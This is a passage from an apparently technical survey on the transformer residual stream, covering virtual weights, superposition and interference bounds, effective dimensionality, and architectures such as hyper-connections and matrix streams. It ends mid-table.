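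As expected, pairings of an earlier head's output with a later head's queries, keys or values also differed strongly from random. But shared use of popular directions could raise those scores too, which is a reason to treat Wang's figure of 70 to 89 per cent as evidence that training organises the stream, and to rely on the trained-pair baseline and deletion experiments for evidence of particular connections.

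Yamagiwa and colleagues also checked how well each measure picks out heads with known roles in the two-name task. They ranked all head pairs in GPT-2 small by each measure and scored the rankings with a summary of precision and recall. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265, compared with roughly 0.25 for a random ranking. Wang recovered the induction circuit with the composition score, so its usefulness seems to vary between circuits. The projection kernel's 30 strongest pairs of each type also leave out some known connections to the inhibition heads.

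One of its strongest hubs is head 4.7, the writer in the earlier example. Its values read directions that many earlier heads write to, and it writes to directions that many later heads read. But the head attends mostly to its own position, where the stream already carries the same information forward. Yamagiwa and colleagues do not determine what the head adds.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found much less structure in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It compared heads within one layer that help move information from the previous token. The subspaces these heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and the subspaces they wrote to overlapped slightly more. The paper calls these effects "very weak". Its baseline may partly explain why the results differ from those of Yamagiwa and colleagues. Bushnaq,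 Braun and colleagues weighted both the real and the random subspaces by how much the stream varies along each direction, which already accounts for popular directions.

Their work also raises the question of whether heads are the right units for a map. They split each weight matrix into many parts, each with one read direction and one write direction. They trained these parts so that only a few matter on any input and the rest can be removed in any combination. Many of the parts spanned several heads. Removing a single query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of the layer that had attended to them heavily. A map with one node per head would show this mechanism as several components.

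### Virtual weights between features

Researchers can also map connections between features. A transcoder is a small network that has a large dictionary of features, like a sparse autoencoder, but approximates the output of an MLP block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They showed that the effect of one feature on another splits into a part that depends on the input and a part that depends only on the weights. These parts correspond to the activation of 3 and the virtual weight of 2 in the four-dimensional example.

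Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all the MLP blocks together. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer but has a separate write vector for that layer and every later one. If a source feature s writes along w_s(l) at layer l, and a later target feature t reads along r_t, their virtual weight is

V(s, t) = the sum over l of r_t · w_s(l),

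where l runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. For instance, if the source writes along (0, 0, 1, 1) at layer 1 and (0, 0, 1, 0) at layer 2, and the target reads along (0, 0, 1, 1) at layer 3, the virtual weight is 2 + 1 = 3. This covers only the direct route through the stream. Effects that pass through attention heads also depend on where those heads attend.

Most pairs of features have a nonzero virtual weight, even if the connection is of no use. Suppose a model has n features, each of which should affect only one counterpart in a later layer. The ideal table of virtual weights would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank would be n. But the real table, like the virtual weights between two MLP blocks, has a rank of at most d. If n is larger than d, some entries off the diagonal must be nonzero.

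Whether an unwanted virtual weight matters depends on which features occur together. In the smallest example, three features lie in two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees to one another. Each counterpart receives 1 from its own feature and cos 120° = −0.5 from each of the others, so six of the nine virtual weights are unwanted. If only one feature is active, the other two counterparts receive −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the unwanted weights have no effect. If two features are active, their counterparts each receive 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the unwanted weights halve both signals.

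*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies interference weights in small artificial models. These are connections that are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour and exist only because the features they connect share a stream of limited width. Ameisen and colleagues found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. For example, a feature for French recipes could have a large virtual weight to one for computer memory errors without ever affecting it. The size of a virtual weight alone is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

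### Possible connections and used connections

An attribution graph avoids most of this problem by describing the model's behavior on a single prompt. In the simplest case, the strength of a link is the source feature's activation on that prompt multiplied by the virtual weight, so links from inactive features have zero strength. Olah and colleagues say they studied such graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. They also regard these weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single prompts to explaining the whole model.

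The connections needed on one prompt may be far fewer than the possible ones. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the subgraph of a given size that best reproduces a model's output on an input. In various language models, a small subgraph made up mostly of early-layer nodes reproduced the most probable part of the predicted distribution. A subgraph that is sufficient for an output may still leave out components that are active and would matter if others were deleted. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing head 4.11 had little effect on induction because other heads compensated.

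A graph of features also describes the transcoder more directly than the model. Bushnaq and colleagues object that such methods replace the network's computation with functions of a different form, which makes the explanation hard to relate to the network's parameters. Cross-layer transcoders are particularly prone to this mismatch because each feature can write to many layers at once. If the model computes something in three steps, the transcoder may reproduce the result with direct connections from the first step to the last. Wang's map has no such reconstruction error because its nodes are the model's own heads and neurons.

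To combine the two approaches, one would rank virtual weights by their typical effect on ordinary text. Connections between features that are never active together would rank last. But the ranking would depend on the texts chosen, and a connection that matters only on rare inputs could look like interference.

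## How many signals can the stream hold at once?

Elhage and colleagues concluded that the stream's bandwidth, the amount of separate information it can carry at one point in the network, must be in high demand. An MLP block typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the 25 MLP blocks that have already written to the stream therefore contain 100 neurons per dimension, and the 25 still to come contain another 100.

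The table repeats the count for GPT-2 small and Qwen3-8B, an open model Alibaba released in 2025. Each of Qwen's 36 layers has 12,288 neurons and 32 heads with 128 output dimensions each.

| | GPT-2 small | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the stream | 768 | 4,096 |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 442,368 |
| Head output dimensions | 9,216 | 147,456 |
| Neurons per stream dimension | 48 | 108 |
| Head output dimensions per stream dimension | 12 | 36 |

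So many components write to the residual stream that most can't have their own dimension. Whether this makes bandwidth scarce depends on what counts as "holding" a signal.

### Three meanings of capacity

In the strictest sense, the stream's capacity is the number of signals that components can read without error. Suppose n signals have write directions w₁ to wₙ and read directions r₁ to rₙ. For exact reading, each rᵢ · wᵢ must be 1 and each rᵢ · wⱼ with i ≠ j must be 0. The matrix of virtual weights between features has rank at most d, so at most d signals can meet these conditions.

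Signals can be read separately even if their write directions aren't orthogonal. Take w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1), with read directions r₁ = (1, −1) and r₂ = (0, 1). If the two signals have strengths 3 and 2, the stream is (3, 0) + (2, 2) = (5, 2), and the readers get exactly 3 and 2. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) constructs an extreme case, with small errors in the readings, where all the write directions are nearly parallel and each read direction is nearly orthogonal to its own write direction. This only works with long vectors, because if all the vectors have length close to 1, each read direction must lie close to its write direction.

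Allowing small errors greatly raises the limit. Garg and colleagues use a standard argument to show that a d-dimensional space has room for at least about e^(dμ²/4) directions whose cosines with one another all lie between −μ and μ. At GPT-2 small's width, this guarantees about 2,200 directions for μ = 0.2 and 32 million for μ = 0.3. At a width of 4,096, it guarantees 6 × 10¹⁷ directions for μ = 0.2. However, once there are far more directions than dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of about 1/√d (0.036 in GPT-2 small) or more in absolute value.

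The third meaning is the number of bits that the vector can store. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the limit as

d · log₂(1 + 2R/δ),

where each coordinate lies between −R and R and two values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable. For example, coordinates between −10 and 10 in steps of 0.01 have 2,001 possible values, or about 11 bits each. A vector of 768 such coordinates can store about 8,400 bits, enough to identify some 540 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary. But components might have no way of reading those bits. The number 37 stores the digits 3 and 7, but no linear read can extract the 7, because it can only multiply the 37 by a weight.

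The second meaning is the most relevant to communication between components, because they read the stream through dot products. But it only counts directions and doesn't account for the many signals that can be present when a component reads the stream.

### Superposition and interference

The stream can store more features than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions. Shi and colleagues count this as superposition only if some decoder can recover each feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. The obstacle to recovery is interference, the error that other active features add when a component reads one feature.

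To estimate its size, give every feature a random direction of length 1, and suppose that k features are active with strength 1. A component that reads along the direction a₀ of some other feature receives the interference

a₀ · a₁ + a₀ · a₂ + … + a₀ · a_k.

Each dot product is the cosine between two random directions. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its square averages 1/d, as in the chance level of the composition score. When we square the whole sum, the products of different terms average zero, because their signs are independent. Only the k squares remain, so the average square of the interference is k/d and its typical size is

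√(k/d).

With 50 active features, this is 0.26 at a width of 768 and 0.11 at a width of 4,096. Suppose a component treats a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5. The interference is approximately Gaussian, so we can estimate how often the reading for an absent feature would exceed 0.5.

| | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical interference from 50 active features | 0.26 | 0.11 |
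| Chance that an absent feature reads above 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.0003% |
| False detections among 100,000 absent features | 2,500 | 0.3 |

The smaller width would produce 50 false detections for every feature present, while at the larger width most tokens would have no false detections.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) allows for features of different strengths. The mean squared interference is then the sum of the features' squared strengths divided by d, so a single feature of strength 10 interferes as much as 100 features of strength 1. Normalisation doesn't change the ratio of signal to interference. Features from earlier layers that no later component uses keep interfering unless something deletes them.

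A trained model's directions aren't random, so √(k/d) is only a baseline. Training can give opposite directions to two features that rarely occur together, which causes little interference. It can also give similar directions to features that often occur together, so that each strengthens the reading of the other. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December". However, this may make an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" harder to represent.

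### Active features matter more than stored features

The total number of stored features, n, does not appear in √(k/d). It matters only because a larger dictionary gives more features the chance to suffer unusually large interference. Vompa proves that, without other noise, a width of

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

is enough to keep every reading's error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the table, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.01.

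| Active features | Stored features | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100,000 | 6,700 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 7,600 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 13,400 |

Storing ten times as many features requires only 14 per cent more width, but doubling the number active at once requires twice the width. The stream can therefore hold a very large number of features if they are sparse, meaning that each token activates only a small fraction of them.

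The guarantee applies to a set of active features chosen independently of the random directions. Garg and colleagues instead require accurate readings for every possible set of k features. In the worst case, all the interfering features push the reading the same way, and the error reaches kμ. Keeping this below ε requires μ to be at most ε/k, so the width must grow as 1/μ², or k²/ε². For 50 active features out of 100,000 and an error of 0.5, their construction with random directions needs a width of about 460,000.

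Garg and colleagues also prove that choosing the write and read directions more cleverly cannot avoid this nearly quadratic growth. The necessary width is of order

(k²/log k) · log(n/k),

apart from a constant that depends on the permitted error. The proof assumes that this error is not too small relative to n and k.

Vompa argues that the weaker guarantee is the right one for language models, since a model processes one input at a time and doesn't have to handle every combination. That seems reasonable for ordinary text, but inputs designed to cause errors can activate exactly the features whose interference adds up. Vompa describes the application to language models as still speculative.

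### How a threshold removes small errors

Sparsity alone doesn't make a purely linear reading accurate. Suppose again that 50 of 100,000 features are active at any time, so each is active on 0.05 per cent of tokens. At a width of 4,096, the variance of the interference is 50/4,096, or about 0.012, but the variance of the feature is only 0.0005. Over a long text, the reading is mostly interference because the feature is nearly always absent.

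A neuron can remove most of this interference with a negative bias. If it computes ReLU(r · x − 0.5), almost every reading of an absent feature becomes 0. When the feature is present, the result is about 0.5 instead of 1, and doubling the output weight compensates for this. Any interference in that reading remains, but the neuron now rarely adds noise to the stream at tokens where the feature is absent.

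Shi and colleagues give an example of two features that share one dimension. The first feature writes +1 and the second writes −1, so the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. One neuron reads ReLU(h) and another reads ReLU(−h). Both readings are exact unless the two features are active together, when they cancel and both neurons output 0. If each feature is active independently on 1 per cent of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000, and the neurons capture 99 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear reading captures only half, however rare the features are.

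A nonlinear read can't recover information that the sum has lost. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in a plane, activating all three equally gives a sum of zero, the same vector as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU doesn't avoid the nearly quadratic growth. If a neuron fires exactly when a feature is present, its linear reading must be higher for every input with the feature than for every input without it.

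More elaborate decoders can do much better. Basis pursuit, a method from compressed sensing, finds the feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed vector. With suitable directions, it exactly recovers every combination of k features at a width of order k · log(n/k). But it has to solve an optimisation problem, which a single read from the stream can't do. Vompa suggests that successive transformer layers could refine their estimates in a similar way, but doesn't show that language models do this.

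### Computing new features

Components also have to compute new features from the ones stored in the stream. Theoretical work on this usually studies features that are either 0 or 1 and the logical operation AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. A single neuron can compute the AND of two features b₁ and b₂ as ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1). Using one neuron for each pair of n features would require n(n − 1)/2 neurons.

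*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) describes a construction that needs far fewer neurons for large n. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it fires if at least two features in its subset are active. The AND of two features is estimated by averaging all the neurons whose subsets include both. If both features are active, all these neurons fire. If not, a few may fire because of other features, but the average stays close to 0 when few features are active. One layer can compute all the ANDs with an error of at most ε.

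When the inputs are themselves in superposition, this takes about √n/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives the weaker figure of n^(2/3). The result requires a fixed number of active features and uses feature directions picked for the construction.

Even if the inputs aren't in superposition, the number of neurons grows with the eighth power of log n. For a million features, Shi and colleagues put that factor at about 25 billion, while using one neuron per pair of features would take 500 billion. At an error of 0.1, dividing by ε² multiplies the 25 billion by 100, giving 2.5 trillion, which is more than one neuron per pair would take. The result shows how pairs of features can share neurons, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate for a model of any existing size.

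Errors can also build up from layer to layer. To limit this, Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that round noisy values back towards 0 or 1. They report that a network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5. The result requires that only a few features are active at any stage, and the network may still fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the supporting argument as a proof sketch.

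Adler and Shavit proved limits in the other direction in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). They consider a single architecture that can compute any ordered list of M ANDs, given the right weights. The weights must therefore specify the order of the outputs. Specifying one of the 1000! possible orders of 1,000 outputs takes about 8,500 bits, and for M outputs it takes about M · log M bits. If each weight stores a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of M · log M weights. A layer that connects N neurons to N others has N² weights, so with a fixed number of layers, N must be at least on the order of √(M log M).

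| Result | What the network computes | Neurons | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, one layer | All ANDs of n features | About √n/ε² | Fixed number of active features |
| Hänni and colleagues, many layers | A circuit of width W | About W^(2/3) | Few active features at every stage; rare failures allowed |
| Adler and Shavit, minimum | Any ordered list of M ANDs | At least about √(M log M) | Fixed depth and bits per weight |
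| Adler and Shavit, construction | Any ordered list of M ANDs | About √M · log M | At most two active features |

As Shi and colleagues point out, the minimum in the third row does not apply to a single fixed function. The first row therefore does not contradict it, even though there are about n²/2 pairs of features and √n neurons are far fewer than √M. Hänni and colleagues always compute the same full set of pairs, whereas Adler and Shavit's network must be able to produce any list in any order.

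The number of features a stream can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of arbitrary new features a layer can compute grows only roughly with the square of the width. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 4.7 million weights. If each weight stored 2 bits, the counting argument would limit the block to about half a million arbitrarily chosen ANDs.

*Compressed Computation* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2025) presents a related theory in which many small neural networks, rather than individual logic gates, are compressed into one large network. How many fit depends on the small networks' total parameter count, not their neuron count. This agrees with Adler and Shavit's result that weights are the scarce resource.

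### Does training find such solutions?

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. *Compressed Computation* trained one-layer networks on Hänni and colleagues' task and analysed a dense circuit for it, whereas Hänni and colleagues' circuit was sparse. Shi and colleagues also recount a dispute about a network with 50 ReLU neurons and a residual connection, which Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 to apply ReLU separately to 100 sparse features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which Braun and colleagues took as evidence that its neurons computed more than 50 functions.

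In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the residual connection. Its fixed random directions overlapped, so the training target for each feature included small amounts of the others. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the rest. It computed in superposition, spreading its neurons across all 100 features, only when they penalised large errors more heavily by using the fourth power. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

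Even if a linear probe can read the AND of two features from a language model's activations, later components might not use it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights makes all such ANDs readable by a suitable linear probe, so the probe might be detecting a by-product of random weights.

### Are neurons a good measure of demand?

Elhage and colleagues count every neuron as a potential sender. By halfway through GPT-2 small, 18,432 neurons could have written to the stream. If they all sent separate signals of equal strength along random directions, the typical interference would be √(18,432/768) ≈ 4.9 times the strength of each signal, and components could read almost nothing reliably. Since the model works, its neurons can't all be using the stream this way at once.

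One reason is that a neuron with an activation of 0 writes nothing. If only 1 per cent of those neurons were active, all with equal strength, the interference would fall to 0.49, and with 10 per cent it would be 1.5. The share of neurons active on a typical token therefore affects demand far more than the total number does. GPT-2's activation function rarely outputs exactly 0, so what matters for this model is how much of the total squared strength comes from a few strong writes.

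The count for heads has a similar problem. A head can write anywhere in its 64 dimensions, but it adds only one vector at each token. By the middle of GPT-2 small, 72 heads have added 72 vectors to each token's 768-dimensional stream. Their combined 4,608 output dimensions describe everything they could write across many texts. One vector can carry several signals, so the number of vectors isn't the number of signals either.

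Writes can also be correlated. Ten neurons that always fire in fixed proportions write along a single direction, so together they carry one signal. Wang found almost no correlation between random pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small, so exact duplicates are probably uncommon. But weak correlations across thousands of neurons can confine much of their combined output to relatively few directions.

Neurons can also carry more signals than there are neurons. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron contributes to many ANDs, and each AND depends on many neurons. A trained model could therefore have far fewer or far more separate signals than neurons.

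## Does the width of the stream limit trained models?

In theory, a stream can hold far more features than it has dimensions, but trained models may use little of this capacity. Some researchers have measured how much of the width a model uses. Others have widened the stream while keeping the rest of the model about the same size, to see whether the model's predictions improve.

### How much of the width do models use?

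Elhage and colleagues remarked in 2021 that the embedding and unembedding matrices mostly interact with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for the layers in between.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured the effective dimensionality of the residual stream in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained on web pages. In the middle layers, the stream varied along roughly 170 to 195 effective dimensions, about a quarter of its 768 dimensions.

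The layers also seem to share the same quarter of the stream. Vectors from layers 8 to 11 had 183 effective dimensions when taken together, barely more than the highest count for any one of those layers, 175. Oskin estimates that four separate subspaces of that size would need about 600. However, some overlap is inevitable because the stream is additive, so the vector at layer 11 still includes most of what earlier components wrote. Measuring only what each layer adds would better test whether the layers write to the same subspace.

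Using few dimensions can be a sign of poor training rather than efficiency. Oskin trained eight copies of the model that differed only in their random starting weights and data order, and three trained badly. The early layers of those three used 30 to 46 effective dimensions, compared with 98 to 107 in the five good copies.

### What a dimension count measures

Oskin's measure is the participation ratio. To calculate it, researchers record stream vectors for many tokens and use PCA to find the variance along each of d orthogonal directions. If the variances are λ₁ to λ_d, the standard formula is

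(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is k. Different measures can disagree widely when the variances are unequal, for example when one direction has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Directions with any variance | number of λ above 0 | 100 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p ln p), where p = λ / Σλ | 19.7 |
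| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | Σλ / largest λ | 2.0 |

A few outlier coordinates can therefore make the participation ratio very small. Oskin first set aside the coordinates with the highest variance, so the figure of a quarter depends partly on that choice.

The remaining three quarters of the width are not empty either. If 150 directions had a variance of 1 and the other 618 had a variance of 0.05, the participation ratio would be 216, even though the stream varied along all 768. A component could read a weak direction as strongly as the others by using read weights about 4.5 times larger. Rare features also add little variance, but they may determine the prediction on tokens where they are active.

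Some counts of dimensions have little to do with the stream's width. Eliasof (2026) found in *How Language Models Compress and Compare* that effective rank falls in the middle layers of 14 models and rises again later. This rank describes how much the token positions within one prompt differ. It cannot exceed the number of tokens minus one, so a 60-token prompt would give at most 59, however wide the stream.

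### Sending a signal along a random direction

Oskin tested whether the model has room for another signal by adding a channel to it. An attention head installed in layer 8 detects a chosen token and writes a random direction to the stream. A neuron installed in layer 10 reads that signal and raises the logit of a target token.

In one example, the head responded to "did" and the neuron promoted "good". At positions where the head fired, "good" rose from rank 920 to rank 3 in the model's predictions. Elsewhere it fell from 1,751 to 1,816. The installation raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.111 nats, a 12 per cent increase in perplexity. Across 24 combinations of tokens, the target token had a median rank of 29 where the condition held and 4,970 elsewhere.

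A further test confirmed that the signal passes between the two components. The write alone raised an unrelated target token by a factor of 1.1, the neuron alone by a factor of 1.0, and the two together by a factor of 3.5.

The random direction is private only in the sense that no existing component was trained to read it. On average, √(175/768) ≈ 0.48 of its length lies within the space that the model already uses. When Oskin repeated the construction with directions taken from the model's own representations, the results were just as good. The accuracy of Oskin's estimate of the signal as it arrives at the reader mattered far more. As Oskin used more examples for that estimate, the ratio of the target's rank elsewhere to its rank at the marked positions rose from 5 to 72. The experiment shows that the stream can carry another signal over two layers, but not that 580 dimensions are idle.

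### Confining writes to a small subspace

A stronger test is to train a model that cannot use most of the width. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Subspace Networks* because their company, Pluralis Research, wants to train models on computers connected by ordinary internet lines, where sending whole stream vectors from layer to layer is slow.

One method for training a model across several computers forces the output matrices of all attention and MLP blocks to write into a shared k-dimensional subspace, which moves slowly during training. Everything the blocks add to the stream then lies in this subspace. The sending computer subtracts the fixed part of the embedding and transmits k numbers, from which the receiving computer can restore the full vector exactly.

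Ramasinghe and colleagues report up to 99 per cent compression without slower convergence. At a width of 4,096, that would leave about 41 dimensions for everything the layers write. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model across four regions, and it converged as well as models trained in a data centre.

Restricting the token embeddings to the same subspace did harm the model, so they kept a fixed part of each embedding at full width. Apparently the stream needs many dimensions to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens but far fewer for what the layers add. The comparison measures convergence in training, though, so such a narrow channel might still hurt performance on tasks where a model must track many things at once.

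### Replacing the stream vector with a matrix

Widening an ordinary transformer doesn't isolate the effect of width, because every read and write matrix grows with the stream. In a model shaped like GPT-2 medium, doubling the width doubles the number of parameters and raises the computation per example by about 94 per cent. In *Residual Matrix Transformers*, Mak and Flanigan (2025) avoid this by storing a matrix for each token instead of a vector. Doubling the size of their stream raises the parameter count and the computation per example by less than 1 per cent each.

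An attention head still produces a vector x, usually of 64 numbers. To write it, the head multiplies it by a learned key w and adds the matrix w xᵀ to the stream. A later head reads with its own key r. If two heads have written, it receives

rᵀ(w₁x₁ᵀ + w₂x₂ᵀ) = (r · w₁) x₁ᵀ + (r · w₂) x₂ᵀ.

Suppose the first head writes the message (3, 1) with key (1, 0) and the second writes (2, 5) with key (0.6, 0.8). The stream then has the rows (4.2, 4) and (1.6, 4). Reading with key (1, 0) gives (4.2, 4), which mixes both messages. Reading with (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to the second key, gives (2.4, 0.8), or 0.8 times the first message. A reader can separate more messages when the keys have more dimensions.

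Mak and Flanigan trained matching pairs of models with 46 to 405 million parameters. In each pair, the matrix stream was 2.5 to 4 times larger than the ordinary one. The table shows what each design needed to reach the best loss of the largest ordinary transformer.

| Resource | Transformer | Matrix stream | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 million | 305 million | −25% |
| Training tokens | 6.0 billion | 3.6 billion | −41% |
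| Computation (operations) | 1.18 × 10¹⁹ | 0.50 × 10¹⁹ | −58% |
| Time | 1.86 × 10⁵ | 1.94 × 10⁵ | +4% |

The savings in computation did not make training faster. They also can't be credited to the larger stream alone, since each head now reads and writes through short keys instead of full matrices. In a separate experiment, Mak and Flanigan enlarged the stream while keeping model size and computation fixed, and performance also improved. This is the most direct evidence that a larger stream helps, but it comes from small models.

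### Parallel streams with learned connections

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, keep several streams for each token. The model starts with n copies of the embedding, and every sublayer has three sets of learned weights that determine how it uses them. If X is the n-by-d matrix of streams and F is the sublayer, the update is

X(l+1) = M X(l) + q F(p X(l)).

The n read weights in p combine the streams into a single vector of width d, so the sublayer doesn't grow. The n write weights in q determine how strongly the sublayer's output goes into each stream, and the n-by-n matrix M mixes the existing streams. In the better-performing version, all these weights also depend on the current token's streams. After the last layer, the model adds up the streams and applies the unembedding.

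For example, two streams of width 2 hold (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the sublayer reads each with weight 0.5, so it receives (1, 2). The mixing matrix M then replaces each stream with three quarters of itself plus one quarter of the other, which gives (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 3). If the sublayer outputs (1, −1) and writes it only to the first stream, that stream becomes (2.5, 0).

A later sublayer can have different read weights and so receive a different combination of earlier writes. If it reads only the second stream, it won't receive a write to another stream until mixing carries some of it into the second. In an ordinary residual stream, every later component receives the same sum.

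With four streams, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.559, compared with 2.581 for the ordinary version. Its average benchmark accuracy rose from 70.1 to 71.0 per cent, while computation per token increased by less than 0.2 per cent. A mixture-of-experts model converged 1.8 times faster than its ordinary version. It gained 6 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but only 0.2 on WinoGrande, a commonsense test.

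Zhu and colleagues also calculated how much each layer's output contributed to the input of every later layer. Most layers relied mainly on the few layers just before them and on some of the earliest ones. The token embedding contributed to most layers, but the model had largely removed it from the final output, where it could interfere with predicting the next token.

### Stability and use in large models

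The mixing matrices can destabilise training because their effects multiply. If each of 60 sublayers amplified the streams by 14 per cent, the total amplification would be about 2,600-fold. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025), a study by DeepSeek, reports amplification peaking at about 3,000-fold in a 27-billion-parameter model whose loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

They solve this by requiring M to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. The matrix in the example above, with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), meets this condition. The streams added up to (2, 4) before mixing and still do afterwards. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the guarantee holds over any number of layers. To get such a matrix, the model makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn,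 20 times. The result is only approximate, but the largest amplification fell to about 1.6.

| 27-billion-parameter model | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 43.8 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
| Four streams, free mixing | 48.9 | 63.0 | 26.4 |
| Four streams, constrained mixing | 51.0 | 63.4 | 26.0 |

The constrained model's loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's. A straightforward implementation of four streams moves about eleven times as much data to and from memory as a single stream. Xie and colleagues combined operations to reduce this traffic, and training then took 6.7 per cent longer than with an ordinary stream.

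The drawback of the constraint is that a doubly stochastic matrix can only average the streams. In the example, the difference between them shrinks from (2, −4) to (1, −2), and ten such steps would leave about a thousandth of it. Information stored in the difference would be lost, although a model can avoid this by learning an M close to the identity. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint limits what the model can express, and proposes a different one.

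It is also unclear how much mixing helps. In an ablation by Xie and colleagues, mixing alone, with read and write weights fixed and equal across streams, gave 0.022 of the total 0.027 improvement. But *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites later work that removed the mixing and largely preserved quality.

This may be partly because the ablation used unconstrained mixing. If the streams start as identical copies and every sublayer writes equally to all of them, a doubly stochastic M keeps them identical, and the model is equivalent to an ordinary transformer. In that case, the gain in the ablation must have come from amplifying or weakening earlier writes, which constrained mixing largely prevents.

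DeepSeek has since adopted the constrained design for its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In such a model, the strength of the connection between two components depends on the virtual weights between them and also on the read, write and mixing weights, which can change from token to token. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts activation patching and ablation to models with several streams.

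### Overwriting and selecting earlier writes

Some new designs change what happens to information once it is in the stream. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, replace addition with an explicit erase-and-write step:

x(l+1) = x(l) + β (v − k · x(l)) k.

Here k is the direction of the sublayer's output, scaled to length 1. The model reads the stream's current value along k and moves it towards a target value v. The gate β, between 0 and 2, sets how far it moves. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the target replaces the old value completely.

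Suppose the stream is (2, 1, 4, 2), k is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) and the target is 1. The current value along k is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4. With β = 1, the step adds −3k and the stream becomes (2, 1, 2.2, −0.4), whose value along k is 1. Readings in directions orthogonal to k don't change. But features in superposition usually aren't exactly orthogonal to k, so the step also removes the part of them that lies along k.

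An ordinary sublayer can get the same result only by computing the necessary difference and writing it to the stream. To test whether the built-in step helps, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 124 and 354 million parameters on 49 billion tokens. The erase-and-write step lowered the loss by 0.006 in the smaller model and 0.001 in the larger. Each result comes from a single training run, so the second difference could easily be chance.

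Versions that also store four values for each of the stream's d coordinates gained more, and the best of these lowered the loss by 0.024 and 0.030. Zhang and colleagues then removed the erasing term from two of the small models.

| Small model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 2.8543 |
| One value per coordinate, with erasure | 2.8482 |
| One value per coordinate, without erasure | 2.8608 |
| Four values per coordinate, with erasure | 2.8329 |
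| Four values per coordinate, without erasure | 2.8406 |

Without erasure, the version with four values kept almost two thirds of its gain. The results without erasure may understate what plain addition can do, because these models always write a positive multiple of the sublayer's direction and ignore the length of its output.

With attention residuals, each sublayer selects among earlier outputs using attention over depth instead of token positions, with weights that add up to 1. This works best when the stored items differ clearly. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) compares storing the accumulated stream at each depth with storing only each sublayer's change. In deep layers, the largest weight on a single item was about 0.2 for accumulated streams and 0.6 for changes. Successive accumulated streams share most of their content, which probably makes it hard to single one out. A model with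 7.6 billion parameters improved by 8.2 per cent over the ordinary version when it used changes grouped into blocks.

### Why more streams help when there is spare width

If a model uses only a quarter of one stream, it seems odd that four would help. *xHC* (2026) argues that the extra streams help because a single stream limits how much information can flow between layers. Zhu and colleagues' experiments on models with about 1 billion parameters partly test this explanation, because several variants store more numbers without giving the model the same control over them.

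| Variant | Numbers stored per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | d | 2.811 |
| ResiDual | 2d | 2.825 |
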